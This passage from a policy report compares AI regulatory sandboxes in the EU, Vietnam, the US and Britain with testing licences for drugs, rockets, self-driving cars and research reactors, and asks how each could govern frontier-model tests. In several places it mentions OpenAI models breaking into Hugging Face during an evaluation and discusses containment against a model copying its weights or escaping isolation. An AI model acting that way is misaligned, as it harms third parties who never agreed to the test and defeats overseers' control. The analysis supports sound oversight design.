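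The nearest working example is in Hanoi, where the city government gave two companies permission on September 10 to run controlled tests. Viet Nam News' *Hà Nội launches regulatory sandbox for autonomous vehicles, rare earth technology* (2026) describes a 24-month trial of self-driving buses, taxis and other vehicles by the company Phenikaa-X, and a trial of a process for producing rare earth oxides. The article doesn't mention Decree 142, and refining rare earths isn't AI, so at least one of the permissions must rest on other rules. Trương Việt Dũng, vice chairman of the city's People's Committee, said the sandbox was not a way of granting or withholding approval case by case, which seems inconsistent with the two approvals the city had just given.

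In Hanoi's self-driving car trials, a driver stays in the car to take over if something goes wrong, and city departments have to set up monthly or quarterly reviews, according to VietNamNet's *Phó Chủ tịch Hà Nội đi ô tô tự lái thử nghiệm*. When the trials end, those departments must decide which technology is ready for sale and report which rules got in the way. Phenikaa-X had already done more than five years of research and tens of thousands of kilometres of trial driving. Officials considering a newly trained frontier model would have much less evidence to go on.

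### Joining a sandbox in the EU

In the EU, the hospital assistant would count as a high-risk system, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding which emergency patients to treat first. High-risk systems have to meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The company could join a sandbox while it works out how to meet these requirements, but joining is optional.

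According to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, a sandbox under the AI Act can cover developing and training a system as well as testing it. A company applies to the national authority, which should reply within three months under Article 58. Small companies take part free of charge. The Commission's draft rules allow authorities to recover their costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

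If the authority accepts the company, the two agree on a plan, which could include a trial in the hospitals or only tests on old records. The Act sets no maximum length, but the period must suit the complexity and scale of the project, and the authority can extend it. Officials advise the company during the work and can suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, if nobody finds an effective way to reduce a serious risk.

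The main benefit for the company, under Article 57(12), is that the authorities can't fine it for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. For breaches of the high-risk rules, those fines can otherwise reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for a small company. The protection covers other laws only if the officials responsible for them took part in the supervision and gave guidance. The hospital assistant may also be a medical device, so the company would want the medical-device regulator involved from the start. The company still has to pay compensation if the assistant harms a patient.

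An EU sandbox protects a company that makes honest mistakes, but the requirements still apply. A Vietnamese certificate can lift or reduce requirements for the length of the test.

When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. The company can show the report to the bodies that check its product before sale. They have to count the report in the company's favour and speed up their checks to a reasonable extent, but they can still fail the product.

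### Real-world tests outside a sandbox

The company could also test its system in the hospitals without using a sandbox, under Article 60, which covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It would submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test may last only as long as its aims require, and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

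Patients generally have to give informed consent under Article 61, and they can withdraw at any time. Staff must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. The company must report serious incidents to the authority and either fix the problem immediately or suspend the test. Article 60 does not protect companies from fines, but it may well be the quicker route for a company that only wants a six-month test in two hospitals.

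The condition that the system's output can be reversed suits a product that gives advice, since a nurse can ignore a bad ranking. It would be much harder to meet for a model that acts by itself. For example, if a model under test copies a company's customer records to another computer, nobody can reverse that.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act originally required every member state to have a sandbox running by August 2, 2026. Most governments were going to miss that date, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, gave them more time. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed in May to move the deadline to August 2027. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval on June 29.

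The Omnibus also allows an EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the Commission's proposal, the sandbox would open in 2028 (CMS, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) and take only systems that the AI Office supervises.

The proposal also put off the main duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses, to December 2027 at the latest. Such a delay makes sandboxes less attractive in the meantime, because protection from fines does little for a company until the rules it might break apply to it.

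The Commission has separately proposed a Council recommendation on sandboxes in general. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, the proposal is meant to create a common framework for areas that EU law does not yet cover. A Council recommendation doesn't bind governments, and AI already has its own sandbox rules, so adopting it would probably change little for AI developers. It could matter more to a company whose product, such as a delivery robot, falls between several sets of rules.

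### Whether a frontier model can enter

A product built on a frontier model can enter an EU sandbox. The planned EU-level sandbox would suit even the big developers, because the AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model. A company that trained its own model could enter a tutoring service or medical chatbot that runs on it.

The AI Act's sandbox articles cover AI systems, and according to its preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The laboratory from earlier sections, which wants to see whether its new model can attack 40 repaired software flaws, could add a simple interface to the model and call the result a system. A lenient authority might accept this, but the laboratory would gain little. Its isolated test is already legal under the Act's research exemptions, and national officials who mostly deal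 with hiring software and medical products would have little useful advice about hacking. It's also unclear whether their guidance would protect a developer from the Commission, which fines the makers of general-purpose models under a separate article.

Vietnam's rules raise the same difficulty. Decree 142's risk levels apply to AI systems, and to models only when they are components of a particular system, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Portail électronique unique sur l'intelligence artificielle*. Officials do want generative AI in the scheme, and Tú said that a Vietnamese generative system can take part if it meets the conditions. So the developer of a large Vietnamese language model could probably get a certificate for a chatbot built on it.

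If the laboratory applied in Vietnam for its hacking test, the application might well go to the wrong authority. The test uses no personal data and connects to nothing outside the building, so judging by the published examples, it could count as level 1 or 2. A provincial government would then appraise a model that can break into computers. The Ministry of Public Security might claim the case, since the examples aren't a complete list. But the levels depend mostly on what data a system handles and what it connects to, and for a frontier model they should also depend on what the model can do.

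Neither scheme deals with a ban on running the model, because neither the EU nor Vietnam has one. If either did ban unapproved frontier models, Vietnam's certificate would be easier to adapt, because it already lists the permitted activities and can lift legal requirements.

### Waivers in the United States and Britain

Two American states have waiver schemes in operation. The federal and British versions are proposals.

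| Scheme | What officials can relax | For how long | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (US bill, 2025) | Rules that federal agencies enforce | Two years, with up to four renewals | Any rule that the agency declines to waive |
| Texas (since January 2026) | State licensing and other state rules | Up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause | Federal law, and the state AI law's core bans |
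| Utah (since May 2024) | State rules, by individual agreement | 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 | Federal law |
| AI Growth Lab (UK proposal, October 2025) | Particular requirements in fields such as health care and transport | A limited time | Consumer protection, safety, workers' rights and other "red lines" |

Texas set up its sandbox programme in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. A company can test a system without a licence it would normally need, and neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish it for breaking a rule the programme has waived. In return, the company sends the state a report every quarter. The programme cannot waive the act's central bans, such as those on AI intended to encourage suicide or crime.

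Utah negotiates each case separately. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the AI could issue renewals without a doctor approving each one. Providing medical care to paying customers is a success for a waiver scheme, but a testing licence would forbid it. The staged start is still worth copying because it gives the company more freedom only after a fixed number of checked results.

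As introduced, the SANDBOX Act would put the White House's science office in charge of sending each application to the agencies whose rules are in question. An agency that didn't respond within 90 days would count as having no objection. This default, like the EU's 30-day rule, protects applicants from slow officials. It might be tolerable for a hospital product with a nurse making the final choice, but it would be a bad rule for a hazardous test of a frontier model, because the applications that take officials longest to understand are the most likely to go through without a review.

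In October 2025 the British government asked for comments on an AI Growth Lab, which would let companies try AI products under modified rules in several industries. If a trial went well, ministers could make the modified rules permanent. A testing licence isn't meant to lead to a permanent rule change, because laboratories don't usually want everyone else to have the right to repeat a dangerous experiment.

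A frontier developer could use any of these schemes to bring a product to customers, but it has little need for them when testing in its own laboratory, because no general federal law in the United States requires permission to run a powerful model. A law that banned possession of such models, like the one Sanders and Casar want, would create that need, but a scheme for suspending agency rules would probably not cover a criminal ban that Congress passed. The exception would have to be in the same law as the ban.

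### How sandboxes have performed

EU sandboxes have hardly any results yet. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) reports that in August 2025 only Spain had a working sandbox. Five countries were building one, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. These figures cover 26 of the 27 member states. The Regulatory Review still put the number of working sandboxes at one in May 2026. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a pilot project that simulated a sandbox, which is useful practice for officials but did not authorise any tests.

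Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems in 2025. Marcelin reports that the experience helped the Spanish authority, AESIA, publish guidelines that December on how to comply with the Act. The guidelines also benefit companies that never applied to the sandbox. They aren't evidence that the 12 systems became safer, which would require comparing them with similar systems outside the sandbox.

Ahern also gives reasons companies might stay out of sandboxes. They worry about showing confidential information to a regulator, the authority can't relax the rules for them, and a good exit report doesn't create a legal presumption that the product complies. Following the EU's official technical standards does create that presumption, so a sandbox can mean more work for a weaker result. Confidentiality would matter even more to a frontier developer, whose model weights and training methods are worth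 far more than a start-up's product. A developer that expects its rivals to stay out also has little reason to be the first to disclose its information.

Cost is another obstacle. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits of a sandbox. Báo Mới's *Sandbox và bài toán năng lực của doanh nghiệp* argues that a Vietnamese firm with cash-flow problems and too few specialists can't easily manage a long test that needs standardised data and a safety plan. Frontier developers have the money and the specialists, so these obstacles would mainly affect universities and small safety laboratories.

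Financial regulators have much more experience with sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, for companies with new financial products. Its own review in 2017 covered the first two rounds, in which 146 companies applied, 50 got in and 41 tested. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after their tests. However, the FCA had picked these firms because they looked promising, and the review had no comparison group.

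In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Bank for International Settlements, 2020), the economists Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues dealt with this problem better. They compared how much money firms raised before and after joining the FCA's sandbox with what happened over the same period at firms that had not joined. Firms that joined raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of getting any funding rose by about half. The economists thought the regulator's supervision gave investors better information about the firms and made the legal position clearer. The comparison can't completely rule out that the FCA chose firms that would have done well anyway.

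The FCA has since become more selective or attracted weaker applicants. Báo Mới reports that it received 142 applications and accepted 14 in the 2025–26 financial year, though some applications may still be awaiting a decision. Singapore's central bank has accepted only 19 firms into its sandboxes since 2016, and 15 of them finished and received a full licence. It took a median of about three months to handle an application.

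### Why financial tests are a poor guide to frontier models

Most firms that got a limited permission in Singapore went on to earn a full one, which seems encouraging for testing licences, but the group was small and carefully chosen, with only 19 firms in ten years. The financial studies also measure whether firms raised money or reached the market, while a testing licence is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. If a licensed test showed that a model could attack power grids and the developer then withheld it from release, the licence would have worked well, but the company would count as a failure in a study of funding.

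Financial sandboxes also control harm by limiting the number of customers. Suppose a start-up tests a payment app on 500 people, none of whom can keep more than £200 in it. If the app fails completely, the customers lose up to £100,000, which the company can set aside before the test begins. Doubling the number of customers doubles the maximum loss. A regulator can choose a test size at which the firm could cover a total loss, then allow more customers as the firm proves itself.

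That method fails when a product can cause harm without having any customers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that had not agreed to take part in the test, during an internal evaluation. The harm depended on what the models could do and whether they had a way out of the test, not on the number of users. Regulators have no reason to address either factor in the terms of a financial sandbox. Informed consent, which protects patients in a hospital trial, doesn't help because nobody can ask for consent from strangers whom a model might attack.

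A clean record would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After 50 independent tests without a disaster, the true rate of disasters could still be as high as about 6% per test (a standard rule puts the upper limit, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of tests). Society could tolerate that rate for payment apps, where each failure costs £100,000. It would be far too high if a failed test might release a model that nobody can recall, and showing by experience alone that the rate was low enough would take thousands of tests. Regulators would have to judge the precautions in advance, as engineers judge a dam before they fill the reservoir.

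That calculation also works only if the tests are similar. Payment apps can fail in similar ways, so a regulator that has supervised 30 of them knows what to look for in the next one. A new frontier model may have skills that the previous one lacked, so a plan that safely contained the old model may not work for the new one.

Some of the experience from finance carries over, mostly about running an office. Applicants can judge from published entry criteria whether they have a chance. Written terms settle later arguments about what the regulator allowed. Staff get better at handling cases by working on real ones, as AESIA's guidelines suggest. But Singapore's three months would be too slow for a developer that replaces its models quickly.

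## Testing licences in medicine, rocketry, self-driving cars and nuclear power

Four American licensing schemes, for new drugs, experimental rockets, self-driving cars and research reactors, come closer to a testing licence than any sandbox does. In each field the law bans unlicensed use, and a regulator lets companies or universities run tests under conditions that forbid or limit sales. The regulators have also dealt with serious accidents, so there is some evidence of how well the conditions work.

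### Drug trials

A company can't market a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and approval requires evidence from patients. Under an exemption in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), a company with an application in effect may ship the unapproved drug for clinical trials.

A company's application to the FDA to test a drug on people describes the drug, the earlier animal tests and the planned trials. It takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects or lets the company start sooner. But trials on people who can't consent, such as unconscious emergency patients, need the agency's written authorisation before they start.

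Laboratories can test a drug on cells or animals without an application if they follow the shipping rules. Researchers can also run many trials of a drug already on sale without one, if the dose, the method or the choice of patients doesn't significantly raise the risk.

Drug trials usually grow in three phases. Phase 1 gives the drug to about 20 to 80 people to find out how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 gathers the evidence for approval from several hundred to several thousand people. The size of each phase limits how many people a bad drug can hurt and how rare a danger the trial can detect. If none of 80 people has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be almost 4%, by the same three-divided-by-the-number rule that applies to sandbox tests. If none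 of 3,000 people has one, the limit falls to 0.1%.

The FDA concentrates on safety in Phase 1. From Phase 2 it also checks the quality of the science, and it can stop a trial whose design clearly can't meet its aims. An AI regulator would have good reason to copy this, because a hazardous test that can't meet its aims creates risk without any benefit.

A company testing a drug may not sell or test-market it, or promote it as safe or effective, though scientists may publish their findings. To charge patients, the company needs written permission and must show that the drug might offer a significant advantage over existing treatments, that the trial is essential for approval, and that the drug costs too much for the trial to go ahead without payment. It can then recover only direct costs such as ingredients and shipping, and an independent accountant must approve the figures. The company also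 may not unduly prolong a trial after collecting enough data to apply for approval, which prevents it from using the trial as a substitute for bringing the drug to market.

Two bodies supervise each trial. The FDA receives yearly reports and prompt notice of serious, unexpected reactions. An institutional review board, a committee with at least one non-scientist and one member from outside the institution, must approve the trial beforehand and review it at least once a year. Participants must give informed consent.

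The FDA's main way to stop a trial is a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend it. An official can impose one by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. Researchers then stop enrolling people and normally take existing participants off the drug. To restart, the company must answer the FDA's objections, and the FDA must reply within 30 days. If the agency misses that deadline, the trial stays stopped, whereas a new trial can start if the FDA does not respond.

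When the FDA was writing these rules, one commenter wanted most clinical holds to wait until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explained that the agency's procedures had to suit reviewers with little time to decide. Because a trial can start after 30 days without explicit approval, officials need to be able to stop it quickly. An AI law that copied the 30-day start without the immediate hold would be much weaker than the drug rules.

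Regulators can halt a dangerous trial only if they know that something is wrong. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a gene therapy trial run by an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, died in September 1999. The FDA had the power to halt the trial sooner, but it found only after his death that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier participants. In January 2000 it halted the institute's gene therapy trials.

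An application has no fixed end date. The FDA can declare it inactive after two years without participants, or after a year in which every trial is on hold, and can terminate it after five inactive years. The company must then end its trials and recall or dispose of unused supplies. A company whose trials succeed submits a separate application to sell the drug. The regulations encourage it to meet the FDA after Phase 2 so that the last trials produce the evidence the agency will want.

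### Experimental rockets

Rocket companies can fly a reusable rocket on a suborbital flight, meaning one that doesn't reach orbit, under either a launch licence or an experimental permit from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A licence lets them carry paying customers. The FAA's *Experimental Permits for Reusable Suborbital Rockets* describes the permit, which is for research, crew training or showing that the rocket meets the licence requirements. The permit is easier to get but doesn't include the government's help with accident claims.

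According to the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the government has 120 days to decide on a company's application to test a rocket. If it misses the deadline, the company still can't fly, but officials have to notify two committees in Congress within 15 days. This rule puts pressure on a slow office without letting an unreviewed rocket take off. It seems a better default for hazardous AI tests than automatic approval.

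Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Experimental Permits* (2007), an experimental permit covers one rocket design and an unlimited number of flights for one year, and the company can apply to renew it each year. The company can't transfer the permit or use the flights to carry people or goods "for compensation or hire". The permit lists the kinds of design change that the company may make on its own. Any other change that matters to safety needs a modified permit.

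Each flight has to stay inside an operating area, a three-dimensional region that may not contain or adjoin a densely populated area or busy roads, railways or shipping. Engineers continuously calculate where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped, and that point must never leave the area. The company has to show how it will enforce this, either through physical limits on how far the rocket can go or through tested procedures for aborting a flight.

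The rules are strictest when a flight goes beyond what earlier flights have verified, for instance by flying higher or faster. The company must make such flights over land where few or no people live. It must also analyse what could go wrong, including software faults and human error, and make the likelihood of death or serious injury to the public "extremely remote". If a safety system behaves unexpectedly, the company must find the cause and fix it before the next flight. Government observers may watch the work, and officials inspect each rocket before it flies under the permit.

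A fatal accident in October 2014 showed the limits of this approach. SpaceShipTwo, which Scaled Composites had built for Virgin Galactic, broke up over the Mojave Desert during a test flight under an experimental permit. The co-pilot, who had unlocked the movable tail too early, died. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2015 that Scaled Composites had failed to protect against a single human error causing a catastrophe. The permit rules required an analysis of human error, but the FAA had found the company's analysis inadequate and waived the requirement. The operating area still protected people on the ground, and none of them were hurt. It is therefore worth having a second protection that doesn't depend on the first analysis being right.

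Before 2015, a permit lapsed once the FAA had licensed the same design. Congress changed this, so a company can now sell flights on a rocket under a licence while still testing the same design under a permit. AI developers would probably want the same arrangement, because they often keep training a model after releasing it.

### Self-driving cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) uses three permits for self-driving cars. A company first tests with a trained driver in the seat, then without one, and finally applies to put its cars into general use. Mishra (2026) reports that new rules in April extended the system to heavy trucks. The state had previously not allowed driverless heavy trucks on its roads.

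California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the first two stages. A company must test its cars in controlled conditions before they go on public roads, and must have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. Before applying for driverless tests, it must have driven 50,000 miles with a safety driver in the conditions where the cars will operate. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 can be in other states.

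A permit lasts two years, can be renewed, and specifies the roads, areas, hours and maximum speed. A company needs approval, and normally 25,000 more miles of supervised testing, before its driverless cars can go more than 15 miles per hour faster than the permit allows or use a new type of road. The state treats a car that is safe on quiet streets as unproven on a motorway, and an AI model that has been safe on isolated machines is similarly unproven on the open internet.

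During testing, members of the public can ride in the cars, but the company can't accept payment from anyone for the ride. An earlier version of the rules in the California Code of Regulations (2014) also banned payment for carrying goods in trucks. The 2026 list of prohibitions doesn't include that ban, so truck companies can apparently earn money from freight while they test. The California Public Utilities Commission separately regulates robotaxi services, and Inside Global Tech (2026) notes that the new DMV rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

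Companies testing self-driving cars must send crash reports to the DMV, along with monthly lists of the system failures that made a test driver take over. Operators of driverless cars must report each time a car gets stuck in a traffic lane. A company with nothing to report must say so, which lets officials tell a quiet month from a missing report.

The final stage is a deployment permit. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety case and at least 50,000 miles driven under the relevant testing permit. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one. Testing therefore counts towards a deployment permit but does not automatically lead to one.

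The DMV's best-known suspension involved Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the suspension order from California DMV (2023), the robotaxi braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to seven miles per hour.

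Cruise staff met officials the next day. The order states that the video they showed ended at the first stop and that nobody mentioned the second movement. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging.

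On October 24 the DMV suspended both Cruise's deployment permit and its permit for driverless tests. The robotaxi had been operating under the deployment permit, but officials reasoned that the test cars might respond to a pedestrian in the same way. The suspension had no end date. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise could still test with a safety driver, which let the company keep working on the fault under closer supervision. Since 2026 the DMV has also had explicit power to impose smaller restrictions, such as reducing the number of cars or the hours they may drive.

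On the day of the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) renewed the city's call for the utilities commission to reverse the unlimited expansion of robotaxis. A testing stage doesn't help much if another agency allows rapid growth immediately afterwards.

Cruise and the Pennsylvania gene therapy trial failed in a similar way. Each regulator could stop the work at once but depended on the company or researchers for the facts. AI regulators would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse, because most of what a model does inside a laboratory has no witnesses, unlike a car crash.

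### Research reactors

The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a civilian reactor in the United States, with separate licences for commercial and research reactors. Congress told the commission to regulate research reactors only as much as its duties require. Universities hold many of the research licences and use their reactors to train students and study materials.

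Research reactors can also make products for sale, such as medical isotopes, so the NRC needed a way to tell research reactors from commercial ones. Under Section 50.22 of its regulations, a reactor counted as commercial if more than half the annual cost of owning and running it went to producing goods or energy for sale, or to selling services other than research, education and training.

Suppose a university spends $4 million a year on its reactor, including $1.5 million on making isotopes for a drug company. That is 37.5% of the total, so the reactor counts as a research reactor. If the isotope work grew to $2.5 million, or 62.5%, the university would need a commercial licence.

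Congress loosened the test in 2019 to encourage private investment in research reactors. Under the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, up to 75% of a reactor's annual costs can go to commercial sales, as long as no more than 50% goes to selling energy. The university with $2.5 million of isotope work would now qualify.

Together with the 2015 change for rockets and the 2026 change for trucks, this suggests that commercial limits tend to loosen once an industry starts to depend on its testing permits. A commercial ban for AI would probably face similar pressure, and it would be harder to weaken if it were written into statute than if an agency could change it on its own.

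Research reactor licences last much longer than the others. They could run for up to 40 years, and in December 2024 the NRC adopted a rule removing the end date from most of them. Operators have to update their safety analysis regularly instead. A long licence makes sense for a small reactor because its risks change slowly, but a frontier model may be out of date within months, and its developer may have changed it many times by then.

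Each reactor licence sets safety limits, such as a maximum fuel temperature. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and can't restart without the NRC's permission. This rule is useful because it doesn't depend on an official noticing the problem. In February 2021 a fuel element overheated in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's reactor in Maryland because staff had not latched it in place properly. The reactor stayed shut until March 2023.

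The holder of a research licence who wants to exceed its limits on sales has to apply for a commercial licence and meet its requirements. Companies sometimes build a test reactor as a step towards a commercial design. Kairos Power, for example, got permission in December 2023 to build Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee that will not generate electricity.

### The four schemes compared

| Term | New drugs | Experimental rockets | Self-driving cars in California | Research reactors |
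|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Specified trials of a drug, from about 20 people to several thousand | Unlimited flights of one reusable design in a set area | Listed vehicles on specified roads, at specified hours and speeds | One reactor on one site |
| Duration | No fixed end | One year, renewable | Two years, renewable | Formerly up to 40 years; since the 2024 rule, no end date for most |
| Commercial limit | No sale or promotion; recovery of direct costs only with permission | No payment for carrying people or goods | No payment for rides | At most 75% of annual costs for sales, and 50% for selling energy |
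| Supervisor | FDA and a review board | FAA, with a right to send observers | DMV, plus the utilities commission for robotaxi services | NRC |
| Stopping power | Immediate hold, which only the FDA can lift | Changes to the permit at any time; orders to end dangerous flights | Restriction or suspension, immediate if there is an imminent hazard | Mandatory shutdown at a safety limit; NRC orders |
| Route to a full licence | Marketing application based on trial results | Separate launch licence | Deployment permit after a set mileage and a safety case | Separate commercial licence |

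### What an AI licence could copy

Several proposals for regulating AI borrow from these regimes. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before training and one before deployment. Between the two, the developer holds a trained model and has to gather evidence about it. Drug rules cover a similar period with three phases of trials. Mark and Scher like the drug model because developers would deal with regulators at every stage and fewer new risks would appear after approval.

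For AI, the stages should depend on what the model can reach rather than on the number of users. The laboratory with the hacking test could start by testing the model against 40 repaired flaws on isolated machines. If the results were reassuring, it could let 50 engineers use the model with full logging, and then let a few outside companies try it. The regulator could require new evidence before each step, as California does when a company wants to run cars without a safety driver.

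The rocket rule about going beyond verified limits would also work well for AI. If a developer gives a model a new tool or much more time to work, or retrains it to be better at hacking, earlier safe results no longer cover it. The licence could require the developer to run the first such test under its strictest containment, then relax the conditions once the results are known.

Clinical holds would be the easiest part to copy. An AI regulator could stop a test by telephone, give its reasons within a fixed time and require its express permission before work resumed. It could also follow the DMV's example and stop only the riskiest tests, so that the developer could still investigate the problem. But stopping an AI test takes more care than stopping a drug trial, because engineers may need to run the model to find out what it has done.

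A regulator could also adopt the FDA's rule that a trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The rule would apply to routine tests on isolated machines. A test whose failure could harm people who had not agreed to take part would need written permission, as the FDA already requires for trials on patients who can't consent.

Deployment should remain a separate decision with its own application. In the car and drug schemes, good test results are necessary for approval but don't guarantee it. This separation matters more for AI, because companies compete to release models quickly and a laboratory that had finished its licensed tests would press for an automatic right to launch. The drug rule against prolonging trials addresses the opposite problem, where a developer keeps a testing licence to avoid the stricter requirements for deployment.

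Mark and Scher point out that nuclear regulation requires reactors to have built-in features that prevent accidents. For AI, they suggest keeping models on machines with no outside connection and preventing anyone, including the model, from moving the weights out. Nuclear operators also submit safety cases before they build and run power plants, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses this as the precedent for its pre-training reviews. California requires a safety case from every company testing self-driving cars, which shows that the approach can work outside the nuclear industry, although the state will need some time to learn whether the documents predict accidents.

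### Where the comparisons fail

A drug company whose trial the FDA terminates has to recall its unused pills. A regulator could order a laboratory to delete a model, but the order would have no effect on copies that had already been stolen. Making more pills or rockets takes a factory, and the FAA inspects each additional rocket. In aviation, as Mark and Scher explain, one certificate approves an aircraft's design and another approves the manufacture of duplicates. A model can be copied in minutes without a factory, so an AI regulator would have to control access to the weights. The licence would therefore have to require security from the first day, whereas a drug regulator can rely partly on stopping production later.

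The commercial bans also work less well for AI. A drug maker earns almost nothing from a drug in an early trial, and a robotaxi company can't make money from free rides, so both have a strong reason to finish testing and apply for full approval. An AI developer can use a new model to help develop its own software as soon as training ends, so it would still get much of the model's value under a ban on sales. A licence would have to restrict internal use as well.

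The cost test for reactors would fail for a related reason. Suppose a developer spends $900 million a year on training and studying a model and $100 million on running it for customers, who pay it $2 billion. The developer would easily count as a research organisation under either version of the test, because only 10% of its costs go to sales. The test works better for reactors because making more isotopes usually costs more, while the largest cost of a model comes before the first sale.

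The tests also differ in who bears the risk. People in drug trials know that they are taking part and can leave. Pedestrians in San Francisco had not agreed to take part in tests of self-driving cars, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test in which OpenAI's models broke into its systems. In this respect, self-driving cars and rockets are closer to AI than drugs are. California accepts the danger to bystanders partly because one car can hurt only a few people, and $5 million in insurance covers many of the likely claims. The FAA sets how much insurance a rocket company needs by estimating the largest loss that an accident could plausibly cause. Nobody can yet reliably estimate that loss for a model that might spread through other companies' computers.

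The rocket rules also depend on physics. Engineers can calculate where a falling rocket will land, so the FAA can draw an area around it. But a network connection can lead to any computer in the world, and an AI model may find a route its testers didn't know about. An operating area for AI would probably have to be a set of machines with no connection to any others, which would rule out some useful tests.

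In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI badly. They say the regulated product is hard to define exactly, and the possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to estimate their likelihood reliably. They add that harm can spread beyond the user, and that many organisations may be involved in building and running one system.

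Some of these objections apply less to testing licences than to full approval. A licence for one set of weights and a fixed list of experiments covers something clearly defined, even if the commercial product built on that model is hard to define. It also involves only the laboratory and perhaps a few partners. A list of allowable design changes, like the one in the rocket permit, would work for small updates. The uncertainty about harm remains, because a licensing officer has to judge whether a test is safe before anyone has its results. Drug regulators can use animal studies to help with this, but AI regulators would have only the results of smaller or older models, which are a weaker guide.

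Speed is another difficulty. Mark and Scher doubt that ordinary agency procedure can keep up with AI, and think that an approval scheme would need to be more flexible than earlier regimes. The FDA's 30-day wait might be tolerable for a major test, but after 120 days, as for rockets, the results might no longer be useful. A regulator could shorten the wait by approving a laboratory's facilities and procedures in advance and then reviewing only what was new in each test. The FAA already does something similar when it accepts a previously approved safety system and checks only how it fits into the rocket. Mark and Scher also discuss the constitutional limits on licensing, which affect who can issue a licence and on what grounds.

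Nuclear comparisons also depend on how many organisations can build a dangerous model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that only one to three companies operate at many steps in the AI chip supply chain, fewer than make the equipment covered by nuclear export controls. This makes large training runs hard to hide. The paper says its case would be weaker if developers made big gains from better algorithms or learned to spread training across many sites. Inspectors could then no longer find every powerful model by looking for the largest data centres, and a testing licence would bind only the developers who came forward.

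The NRC can set the fuel temperature at which an operator must shut down a reactor, because engineers have tested fuel until it failed. No comparable figure exists for an AI model, but licences could still set cruder triggers for stopping a test, such as any contact with an outside system or any attempt to copy the weights. The laboratory would then need permission to continue.

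## Setting the scope and barring commercial use

An experimental permit covers one rocket design, and a research reactor licence covers one reactor on one site. AI has no equally obvious unit to license. A regulator could license the company, the training run, the model version or the experiment, and each choice leaves something out. A ban on commercial use is even harder to write, because a developer can profit from a new model without selling it.

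### Company, training run, model version or experiment

Licensing the company would be simplest because the regulator would check a laboratory's security, staff and procedures only once, but the laboratory could then test any model until the licence expired. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it has not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A company licence granted in June would have covered all three before the regulator knew about them.

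A licence for a training run covers one event, which officials can check against computing records. It does not cover what happens to the model afterwards. Suppose the laboratory with the hacking test measures its model on the 40 repaired flaws, then spends another month rewarding it for successful attacks. The model is now better at hacking, but the laboratory can argue that it is still the product of the licensed run.

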